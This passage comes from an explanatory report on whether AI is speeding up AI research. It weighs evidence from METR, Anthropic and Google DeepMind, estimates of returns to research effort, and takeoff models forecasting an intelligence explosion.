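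Tadepalli uses the same formula as Redwood Research, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If AI makes labour 2.5 times as productive and research compute stays the same, software progress is about 1.7 times as fast. If research compute also grows 2.5-fold, progress is 2.5 times as fast, with labour contributing 55% of the increase in proportional terms and compute 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in the same way gives 44% for AI and 36% for research compute, with the remaining 20% from other causes.

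The argument also weakens the case for the tenfold uplift. If research compute grew in proportion to labour, an uplift of only 2.5 could make software progress 2.5 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

METR's evidence doesn't rule out experiment compute as the cause. METR was confident that training compute was not the cause, but it didn't say the same about the compute used for experiments. Its interviews offer some support for this explanation. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see what worked, and another said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". METR didn't expect a significant shortage of experiment compute over the next twelve months. Tadepalli takes this as a sign that Anthropic can buy or reassign more chips.

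The weak point is Tadepalli's assumption that each extra unit of research compute costs Anthropic the same as the last. He admits this is probably false, because at some point the company has to take chips away from training or from paying customers. If the cost rises steeply, the company adds less compute and labour accounts for more of the speed-up. But for AI's share to reach 80%, the cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute, which Tadepalli finds implausible. He also rejects the idea that Anthropic was slow to adjust, since that would mean it had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year.

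Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on chips and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, a growth rate of about four times a year according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The company clearly had many more chips for experiments. But this would explain an acceleration only if research compute grew faster than it did before October 2025, and the spending total doesn't show how much went to research and how much to customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how the company allocates compute. Those figures going back to 2024 would be the best test of Tadepalli's argument.

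Part of this disagreement is about what counts as an effect of AI. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited AI with the extra experiments because nobody would have had time to run them without AI. If so, both shares could be right, since most of the speed-up could depend on AI while nearly half of it also depends on the extra chips. The share that depends on chips matters for predicting the effect of a limit on research chips.

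### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind also automated much of its programming in 2026, but its internal capability index rose at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment rather than to AI doing the research.

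The same report contains some of the clearest evidence that AI can write much more of a lab's code without speeding up progress. AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's production code. The share of code changes that were mostly AI's work rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but the capability trend did not change. About 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

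Six weeks later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains his use of the term as AI systems helping scientists design, train, debug and improve their successors. This is a much weaker sense of the term than a loop that runs without people. The lab had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and its parent company, Alphabet, planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure during the year.

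Kavukcuoglu's remark and the October report can both be true. If each improvement takes more work than the last, a lab has to keep adding research effort just to progress at a constant rate. AI could supply much of that extra effort, and so be a major factor in the gains, without making them come any faster. Kavukcuoglu also made his remark after three further releases, and progress may have sped up by then. But he gave no measurement, and more frequent releases don't prove faster progress, because a company can divide the same gains among more models.

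The difference between Google and Anthropic may also be real. They use different indices, and nobody outside the companies has compared them on the same internal data. METR's lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic sped up while others sped up less or not at all. It is equally consistent with Anthropic's index overstating the speedup. Anyone who generalises from METR's assessment to the whole industry has to explain Google's result.

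### Code, surveys and timed tasks

Capability indices measure AI progress, the result that matters most, but provide little evidence about what caused it. Other kinds of evidence cover researchers and their work, where AI's influence is easier to see, and can be used to estimate its effect on progress.

Code volume is the most plentiful evidence. Kwa (2026) used the eightfold rise in code merged per person at Anthropic to estimate a 2.5-fold labour uplift. The simplest case assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that code and other work combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, which gives an uplift of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This result barely changes if the two kinds of work are harder or easier to substitute for each other.

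This is because researchers change how they spend their time. If code is a poor substitute for other research work (σ = 0.5), coding must have become 23 times faster to produce eight times as much code, because researchers would now spend only 17% of their time on it. They would use the hours saved for other work, and the uplift would be 2.75. If code is a good substitute (σ = 2), coding need only be 4.8 times faster, because researchers would spend 83% of their time on it, and the uplift would be 2.9. The differences in coding speed and time spent coding nearly cancel by mathematical coincidence, most closely when code output has risen about 7.4-fold.

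Kwa lowers his basic estimate of the uplift from 2.8 to between 2.3 and 2.7 because AI probably speeds up routine code more than important code. If AI-written code is also 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, the uplift falls to about 2. But longer code can't explain most of the recent increase in code per person, because AI already wrote most of the code at the end of 2025. Code per person was then 2.5 times its old level, and a quarter later it was 5.8 times. The uplift could also be higher than the basic estimate, because AI may help with more than code. If it made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times faster, the basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

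Surveys cover the whole job, including reading, planning and writing, but people judge their own speed badly. The best-known evidence is a trial from early 2025, in which METR randomly allowed or forbade experienced open-source developers to use AI on each task. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have since changed so much that the slowdown is mainly of historical interest, but the developers' misjudgment is still a reason to distrust self-reports. By 2026, so many developers were unwilling to work without AI that METR could not repeat the trial in the same form.

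In a survey METR (2026) published in May, technical workers estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Their median estimate for speed was higher, at 3 times. People complete more tasks with AI, but some are tasks they would not have bothered to do without it. Respondents put the increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. Although their answers were broadly consistent with one another, METR saw tentative reasons to doubt that the gains were so large.

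Anthropic's staff gave higher figures, with a median of 4 in March 2026, but Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that the true labour uplift was that high. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used as evidence in its February risk report, for its small sample, coarse answer options and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

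The table converts estimates of labour uplift and of progress into the same units so that they can be compared. The conversion uses Redwood Research's assumptions that the labour exponent is 0.55 and that two-thirds of progress comes from research. It does not account for any extra research compute or for ideas becoming harder to find.

| Estimate | Labour uplift | Implied speed of research | Implied speed of AI progress |
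|---|---|---|---|
| METR survey, value of work | 1.4–2 | 1.2–1.5 | 1.1–1.3 |
| Kwa, from code output | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Anthropic staff survey, March 2026 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Cotra, from METR's doubled pace | 10 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Anthropic staff, informal reports | 12 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

Kwa's estimate, which covers an earlier quarter, before Anthropic's newest models, implies the same speed-up as METR found across all developers. It is also consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that AI's effect was well short of a doubling. Cotra's uplift implies more than a doubling in the table only because the table leaves out her third step. If the informal reports of 12 were literally true, they would need a similar adjustment to fit METR's index. Converting uplift to speed-up removes much of the apparent conflict between a twelvefold uplift and a twofold speed-up, but the difference between 1.4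 and 2 remains.

Timed tasks avoid the problem of self-reports by measuring what people achieve. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that further trains an existing model. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

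Because both groups used AI, METR didn't need volunteers willing to work without it, and it could repeat the comparison with each new model. The result measures the gain from one model to the next, so it can't be compared with the uplifts in the table, which are for work with AI versus work without it. The task also suited AI well, since a participant can check immediately whether a script runs faster. METR would need a task that takes much longer to score to measure how much AI helps with deciding which experiments to run, where people still do most of the work.

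## Whether diminishing returns stop the feedback loop

Doubling the speed of research once with AI doesn't guarantee a second doubling. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but each new improvement takes more work as the easy ones run out. Progress keeps accelerating by itself only if the automated workforce grows faster than the work each improvement requires. If it grows more slowly, each improvement takes longer than the last, even if AI does all of the research.

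### Ideas get harder to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared progress in various industries, products and firms with the number of researchers behind it. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a computer chip roughly every two years. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In every case they studied, research effort rose and the productivity of each researcher fell sharply.

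AI research, too, has used up some easy gains that developers can make only once. For example, they have already removed duplicated text from their training data and corrected the balance between a model's size and the amount of data they train it on.

However, falling productivity doesn't by itself stop a feedback loop. The chip industry had to hire its extra researchers from outside, whereas each gain in AI software enlarges the automated workforce.

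### The threshold

When AI systems do the research that makes their own software more efficient, progress accelerates if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much research as the one before, and slows if it takes more. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a simple example that measures research in papers. One AI system writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two systems finish them in 1.5 months, and progress is accelerating. If it takes six, they need three months, and progress is slowing. If the number of papers then triples again, to 18, four systems need 4.5 months to write them.

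Economists describe the same contest with a formula that Charles Jones introduced in 1995, known as the semi-endogenous growth model:

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the efficiency of the software, E is current research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much a larger workforce helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If it is below 1, the gain is smaller because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises. If β is positive and the number of researchers stays the same, growth keeps slowing. The model is called "semi-endogenous" because research causes the growth, but steady growth needs a research workforce that keeps expanding for reasons outside the model.

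Full automation would supply that expansion from within. If AI does all of the research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort is proportional to efficiency, so E = c × A, where c depends on the number of chips. Putting this into the formula gives:

growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as the software improves if λ is larger than β, which makes the exponent positive, and slows down if λ is smaller. The threshold is therefore r = 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort, meaning the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

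Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months and λ is 1, so there is no penalty for working in parallel. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but the workforce is twice as large, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long.

| r | Research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed, compared with the last doubling | First five doublings (months) | Time to reach ten doublings |
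|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 20 months |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 | about 510 years |

At r = 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that their sum never exceeds about 20 months, however many doublings we add. Taken literally, this means the software would become infinitely efficient by then, which is impossible, so r would have to fall or another limit would have to take over first.

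Progress can also be very fast for a while when r is below 1. Forethought considers a case where r is 0.7 and automation has already cut the doubling time to one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows throughout, but the software still improves about 30-fold in the first ten months.

In the chip industry, r has been well above 1 even though ideas have become much harder to find. Over roughly forty years, the number of components on a chip doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings, which makes r nearly 5. Forethought cites estimates of about 7 for computing hardware and 5 for the graphics processors on which most AI runs. Those figures count all research spending, though, including equipment. Chan and colleagues point out that r is lower when only labour increases, as it would have to in a software intelligence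 explosion. For the American economy as a whole, r is only about 0.3. If AI research resembled the rest of the economy, full automation on fixed chips would not set off an explosion.

### Estimates from past software progress

Before AI does all the research, researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. If software efficiency doubles every year and research effort doubles every two years, r is 2.

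The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure how much each update improves its play. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* converts these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measures research effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. It estimates r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which is slightly below the threshold of 1 but too close to rule out a value above it. Running tests takes computers as well as people, so this estimate already counts some of the compute that estimates based on people alone leave out.

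There is much less data for other fields. Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement for each of four fields: computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under constraints) and programs that solve logic puzzles called satisfiability problems. It measured research effort by counting the people who published relevant papers. Each estimate therefore combines one data point with a prior assumption about which values of r were likely. All four central estimates were above 1, but none significantly so.

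In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill produced new estimates for three fields of AI, including language models. The table shows their central estimates, with 90% intervals (95% for chess) in brackets where available.

| Field | Epoch AI, 2024 | Ho and Whitfill, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) | |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | |
| Computer vision | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) | 1.3 (0.7–2.1) |
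| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 1.2 (0.4–2.7) |
| Language models | | 1.9 (1.1–3.2) |
| Satisfiability solvers | 3.5 | |

Language models are the most relevant field, and the only one whose interval lies entirely above 1. The growth model uses the number of AI researchers that a given stock of chips can run, which depends on how much compute a finished AI model needs to run. Most of these figures measure something slightly different. The computer vision figures measure the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement learning figures in Epoch AI's study measure how much practice data a system needs. Nobody knows whether research brings similar returns in reducing the compute needed to run a finished model.

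### Reasons to doubt the estimates

Whether r is above the threshold can depend on what we count as research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that AI efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, which gives an r of 1.07. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by only about 23% a year, which would give an r of about 4.4. If we also count the chips used for experiments, research effort grows about 3.2-fold a year and r drops to 0.8. None of these choices is clearly right. Counting only the leading companies' staff leaves out the outside researchers whose ideas they use, while counting everyone includes many people whose work never affects a leading model.

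Past data already reflect duplicated work among human researchers, but millions of copies of one AI system might duplicate more, which would lower λ and therefore r. Even if r stayed the same, a lower λ would make the acceleration more gradual. Ho and Whitfill's estimates, averaged over their three fields, are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Chan and colleagues calculate from these that each doubling would take 76% as long as the last, and that progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, which is hard to believe if they duplicate any work. With the same r of about 1.4, reaching ten times the pace would take 23 months if λ were 1 and 44 months if λ were 0.5.

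The more serious doubt is that the estimates may credit researchers with progress that came from more chips. Software and hardware have historically improved at similar rates, and Epoch AI suggests that faster hardware may have let researchers try more complex ideas. If the hardware stays fixed, and labour and compute combine as in the Cobb-Douglas function described earlier, the condition that Whitfill and Wu derive becomes:

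labour exponent × r > 1

If labour and compute each have an exponent of one-half, r must be above 2 for the feedback loop to overcome diminishing returns, and none of Ho and Whitfill's three central estimates is that high. If labour's exponent is one-third, roughly its share of research spending, r must be above 3. The threshold is 1 only if labour can fully replace experiments.

Some software progress also depends on the size of the models. Gundlach and others retrained older network designs with and without particular innovations. The gains they found combine to a 6,930-fold improvement in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help mainly at large scale account for a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of only 2.6 from everything else over those eleven years. Compared with the growth in staff at the leading companies, this would mean an r of about 0.1. That is too pessimistic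 for a company that already has an enormous stock of chips, since it could keep looking for methods that work at its present scale. But without further increases in scale, it would lose the fresh supply of easy ideas that each increase has brought. Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, also reported in 2025 that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to discover and check.

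Other omissions make the estimates too low. Most estimates cover only the efficiency of the main training run, and leave out later training and the tools that developers build around a finished model. Forethought thinks that including these could raise r by up to a factor of two, and that counting new abilities as well as reductions in compute could plausibly double it again. Its best guess for r is 1 to 4 under current conditions, and 0.5 to 2 if hardware stays fixed. These adjustments are judgements, and each is as large as the gap between the central estimates and the threshold.

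Whatever r is today, it can't stay above 1 forever, because a fixed number of chips can do only so much. At that limit, more research wouldn't help, so r would be zero. Forethought sees no reason why the limit should be just above human ability. Humans were merely the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, and developers will probably train the first fully automated researchers with far more computation than a human brain does by adulthood. If so, AI has a lot of room to learn more efficiently. Also, the sooner AI can do all of the research, the more easy ideas will be left for it to find.

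### When AI does only part of the research

With full automation, doubling software efficiency doubles the research workforce. While people still do some of the work, the same doubling adds less. If it multiplies research labour by only 1.41, for example, the feedback is half as strong, and r has to be above 2 rather than 1 for the loop to overcome diminishing returns.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of the feedback loop by multiplying the effect of better software on AI capability by the effect of more capable AI on research productivity. The loop sustains itself only if this feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. They estimate that this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they put the actual gain at about 9% per point since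 coding agents appeared. Over ten points, a 9% gain compounds to a 2.4-fold increase in productivity, while a 15% gain compounds to a fourfold increase.

By this measure, the loop was not strong enough to sustain itself when the economists published the calculation in September 2026, but the gain per point had been rising. In METR's note on the work, two of them call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft. They are least sure how much research speeds up when models become more capable. Direct evidence on this is still mixed, with different results from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

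A loop that is too weak today could become self-sustaining as AI takes over more tasks. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models what that would take. He objects that the standard growth model treats researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency gains get more work out of each chip on tasks that AI can already do, including by doing them better. Capability gains let AI do tasks that previously only people could do.

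An explosion requires progress in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit how much research gets done. Tadepalli assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between research tasks. At that value, if people still have to do 10% of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour gives at most about 370 times as much research as the human staff could do alone. Cutting that share to 5% raises the ceiling to about 2,200 times. If only capability improves, the company has to spread a fixed amount of AI labour over more and more tasks while ideas keep getting harder to find. Each kind of progress therefore has its own version of r, and both must be above 1 for an explosion. The lower of the two determines how strongly progress eventually accelerates.

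For efficiency, Tadepalli uses the 1.07 already mentioned. Each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed for the next doubling.

To calculate the return for capability, Tadepalli needs to know how quickly the human share of research is shrinking. Nobody measures this directly, so he estimates it from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that AI completes half the time. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software, so software alone would double the time horizon about every 285 days. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. A human share of 10% would fall to 4% after one doubling and 1.6% after two. This gives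 a capability return of 3.45, far above the threshold.

That figure depends on very little data. Only 15 of the tasks Tadepalli used took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5 hours, whereas research projects can last months. If he had included tasks longer than one hour, each doubling of the time horizon would have automated only 30% of the remaining work. The capability return would then be about 1.4, still above 1 but by a much smaller margin.

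To allow for this uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different input values. The 95% intervals were 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency return and 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability return.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (explosion) | 49% |
| Only the capability return above 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency return above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

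Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. It depends on the ranges he chose, and his model leaves out the chips needed for experiments. Counting those chips as a research input would lower his central efficiency return to the 0.8 calculated above. The model may also understate the chance of an explosion, because it allows for neither full automation nor AI becoming much better than people at choosing research directions, except as a gain in efficiency. The more reliable finding is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since its return was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. An explosion would therefore require the cost of running AI systems to keep falling fast, even if they could do nearly every research task.

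### Measuring the returns better

The most useful thing to measure is how fast AI is becoming more efficient. Existing estimates differ about tenfold, and in Tadepalli's simulations this rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency gains led to an explosion, but 85% of those with the fastest fifth did. An AI company could measure these gains by recording every few months how much compute its best system needs to reach the same score on a fixed set of research tasks. Tadepalli currently has to rely partly on the prices of freely downloadable models that answer science questions.

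Cunningham and colleagues also want companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of technical advances AI produces. These figures would fix some of the problems with counting research effort, but they wouldn't fully separate the effect of researchers from the effect of chips, because companies have been adding both at once.

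Experiments could separate them. If a company gave similar teams randomly chosen amounts of compute, as Cunningham and colleagues propose for measuring substitution, it would also learn how much progress continues when compute stops growing. Giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, as Trammell proposes, would measure λ. Keeping one group on that problem for a long time, with a fixed number of chips, would show how quickly its discoveries slow, which β describes. Researchers could also train old and new methods on identical data to find out how much of the past improvement came from better data. If much of that data came from human experts, more AI labour might not be able to supply it.

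Using small models would make all of these experiments affordable. Checking whether the returns are the same for large models would require repeating at least part of the work at full scale, and only a few companies have enough chips to do that.

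## How fast and how far the models say progress would go

A takeoff model combines the speed-up from automated research, the returns to further research and the supply of chips to calculate how AI capability would grow. The models' timelines differ by years. In the fastest, superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at almost every intellectual task) arrives within months of AI research being automated. In the slowest, the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research fades out, and further progress requires more chips.

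The models also use different start and end points for takeoff, which makes their answers hard to compare. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, points out that "human-level AI" and "superintelligence", the two ends of the classic definition, are both vague terms. She prefers to ask how many times faster fields such as batteries and robotics would progress once AI did all of their scientists' thinking. Someone can expect human-level AI very soon and still expect it to change the physical world slowly. Most takeoff models cover only progress in AI itself, rather than in fields like these.

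### Two earlier forecasts

Tom Davidson's 2023 model defined takeoff as the time between AI being able to readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks and being able to readily do 100%. Davidson guessed that this would take 10,000 times as much effective compute. Takeoff would then last four years if effective compute grew tenfold a year, or two years if it grew a hundredfold a year. Effective compute grew through larger budgets, better chips and better software, and AI sped up chip and software research as it took over more of the tasks. This feedback shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. Davidson put the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year at about 25%, less than three years at 50% and less than ten years at 80%.

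The size of the gap was the weakest input. Human brains have only about three times as many connections as chimpanzee brains, which suggests that a modest increase in scale could take AI from a few tasks to all of them. But AI's memory and speed could let it do a fifth of all tasks long before it could do the rest. With Davidson's settings, the model gives a date of around 2040 for human-level AI. With newer figures for chips and algorithms, it gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

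In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. That was their most likely year at the time, and their median dates were somewhat later. They estimated how long people would need to reach each milestone without AI, then shortened those times to account for AI speeding up the work. They put the speed-up at 5 times for AI that matches the best programmers and 417 times for AI that matches the best researchers. A step that would take people thirty years would take six years at the first speed and less than a month at the second. The method's weakness is that nobody can observe how long people would take to build superhuman AI without AI's help.

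### Progress on a fixed stock of chips

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden simulate what would happen after AI took over all AI research at a company that got no more chips. They start by replacing every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives the company 900 times as much research labour. Three inputs then determine most of the result:

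- The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves just after automation than it did in 2020–2024. They use a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research effort, r, already allow for the fixed number of chips here. The range is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- The distance to the limits is how much more efficient software could become before no further gains were possible. The range is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate of about tenfold a year.

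The simulation moves forward one doubling of software efficiency at a time. A doubling took three months before automation, so after an eightfold speed-up the first one takes about 11 days. The formula for the next is:

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here p measures how much adding labour speeds up research, after allowing for duplicated work and shared chips. The threshold is again r = 1, but r falls by a fixed amount with every doubling until it reaches zero at the limit. In the median case, r starts at 1.2 and drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, so progress accelerates briefly and then slows for the rest of the explosion.

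Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from compute. If compute stayed fixed, software would have to improve six times as fast as before to deliver three years of AI progress in one year, and twenty times as fast to deliver ten. They put the chance of the first at about 60% and the second at about 20%. They don't expect thirty years of progress in one year without an entirely new approach to AI, because it would need 30 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains.

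The one-year chances would be about the same if the initial speed-up stayed constant all year, since about 60% of the values in the range of initial speed-ups are above 6 and 17% are above 20. The feedback loop matters more over shorter periods. The simulation gives a 40% chance of three years' progress within four months, but only about a fifth of the initial speed-ups are large enough to produce that without the feedback loop.

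Much therefore depends on the initial speed-up, and the evidence for it is thin. Five researchers estimated that this kind of automation would speed up AI progress by 2 to 20 times, with an average of 5. When they instead estimated the gains from separate sources, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the average was 14.

The distance to the limits is even less certain. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first AI able to automate research takes 10^28 arithmetic operations, about 10,000 times as many as human learning, so matching human efficiency would provide four orders of magnitude of improvement. They add another two to twelve based on guesses about how far AI could improve on human learning, for example with better data. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, two sceptics whom Forethought cites, doubt that an explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude.

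Roughly three years of progress separate GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and ChatGPT from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Six years of progress would multiply effective compute by a million. Using an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, Davidson and Houlden calculate that this could turn 30,000 AI systems that match top experts and think at 30 times human speed into 30 million that are far more capable than any person and think at 120 times human speed.

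The simulation also leaves out any pauses for people to understand the new systems, make them safe or assess legal risks. It assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between labour and compute, which makes it easier to replace experiments with thinking than some of the evidence suggests. But it also leaves out new chips, which makes it too pessimistic about progress.

### Judgement as the engine

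The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, released a more detailed model in December 2025. The AI Futures Model separates coding from research judgement, which covers choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. Takeoff has three stages:

1. AI automates coding. The first milestone is an "automated coder", AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. To date it, the forecasters extrapolate METR's time horizon.
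2. AI's research judgement improves until it matches that of the best human researcher. The result is a "superhuman AI researcher", which makes human researchers unnecessary.
3. AI goes on improving its own judgement. Progress accelerates if judgement improves faster than good ideas run out.

In the third stage, chips for experiments are scarce, so faster coding helps less and less. Better judgement gets more out of each experiment, so it can keep progress accelerating even if the number of chips is fixed. The explosion depends on how quickly AI's judgement improves, but nobody has good data on this.

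With forecaster Eli Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence in less than a year and a 43% chance in less than three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out automation of chip production and the wider economy. In some simulations, the intelligence explosion ended before reaching superintelligence.

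The predicted date of automated coding depends heavily on the shape of the time-horizon trend. Kwa objects in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* that changing one parameter, which controls whether the trend grows faster than exponentially, can move the automated coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049.

To address this weakness, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added a forecast in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They assume that uplift minus 1, the gain over working without AI, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the gain doubles every 5 months, and that an automated coder would provide an uplift of 20. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder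 would arrive in May 2028. If uplift was already 4, as Anthropic's staff reported, the same calculation gives September 2027.

Very fast takeoffs became less likely when the main model was changed so that a company has to train a new system before it benefits from better software.

### A simpler model without superhuman judgement

Kwa's own model has 8 parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33. It forecasts when AI research will be almost fully automated, and leaves out the later explosion. The main equation is:

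yearly gain in S = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People do only the tasks that AI can't, so if f is 90%, each remaining task gets ten times as much human labour. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute matter, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. In a second equation, f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, fast in the middle and slowing as it approaches 100%.

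In Kwa's model, software efficiency is growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold in early 2026, so effective compute is growing 13-fold. At the midpoint of his range for how steeply automation rises with effective compute, the ratio of automated to unautomated work grows about 2.5-fold a year. If AI could do 37.5% of the work in January 2026, also the midpoint of his range, the ratio was 0.6. At a steady pace, it would reach 99, or 99% automation, in late 2031. In Kwa's simulations, growth in chips and staff slows after 2029, and the median date for 99% automation is in 2032.

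In most of the simulations, by 2035 software is at least a thousand times as efficient and research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high. Growth in compute contributes more to this than automation does. 99% automation multiplies effective human labour by a hundred, but with an α of 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, that makes research only 2.5 times as fast.

The date depends mostly on β and on how much extra capability it takes to automate more tasks. The median falls after 2036 only if both values are pessimistic. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

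Several of Kwa's assumptions are deliberately conservative. In the model, AI never automates all of the research, can't make up for a bottleneck in one task by doing more of another, and never gains superhuman judgement that makes experiments more productive. The parameter values are educated guesses, and Kwa built the model in about 15 hours. He couldn't test it on past data because AI did so little research before 2025.

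### Extrapolating the 2026 speed-up

METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled gave forecasters a new starting point, from which Cotra made a simple extrapolation. It took around a year's worth of AI progress to get from a modest acceleration to a doubled pace. If another year's worth doubles the pace again, that doubling will take only six months, because progress is now twice as fast. The next would take three months and the one after that six weeks. In a passage quoted in *Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026), Cotra notes that this pattern leads to infinite capability within a year. She actually expects AI to reach the limits of software efficiency first, but thinks those limits are very far away.

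She calls the extrapolation naive. It assumes that METR's uncertain figure is correct, that the acceleration is smooth, and that each doubling of the pace requires the same amount of progress. If each required 1.5 times as much as the last, the doublings would take 9 months, then about 7, then 5, and so on, and the whole series would take three years. If each required twice as much, the pace would double only once a year. We can't tell from a single observed doubling which of these is right. Häggström adds that it isn't clear whether more realistic modelling would make the date earlier or later.

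Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used several methods to reach a similar conclusion in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They take METR's report to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. They all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

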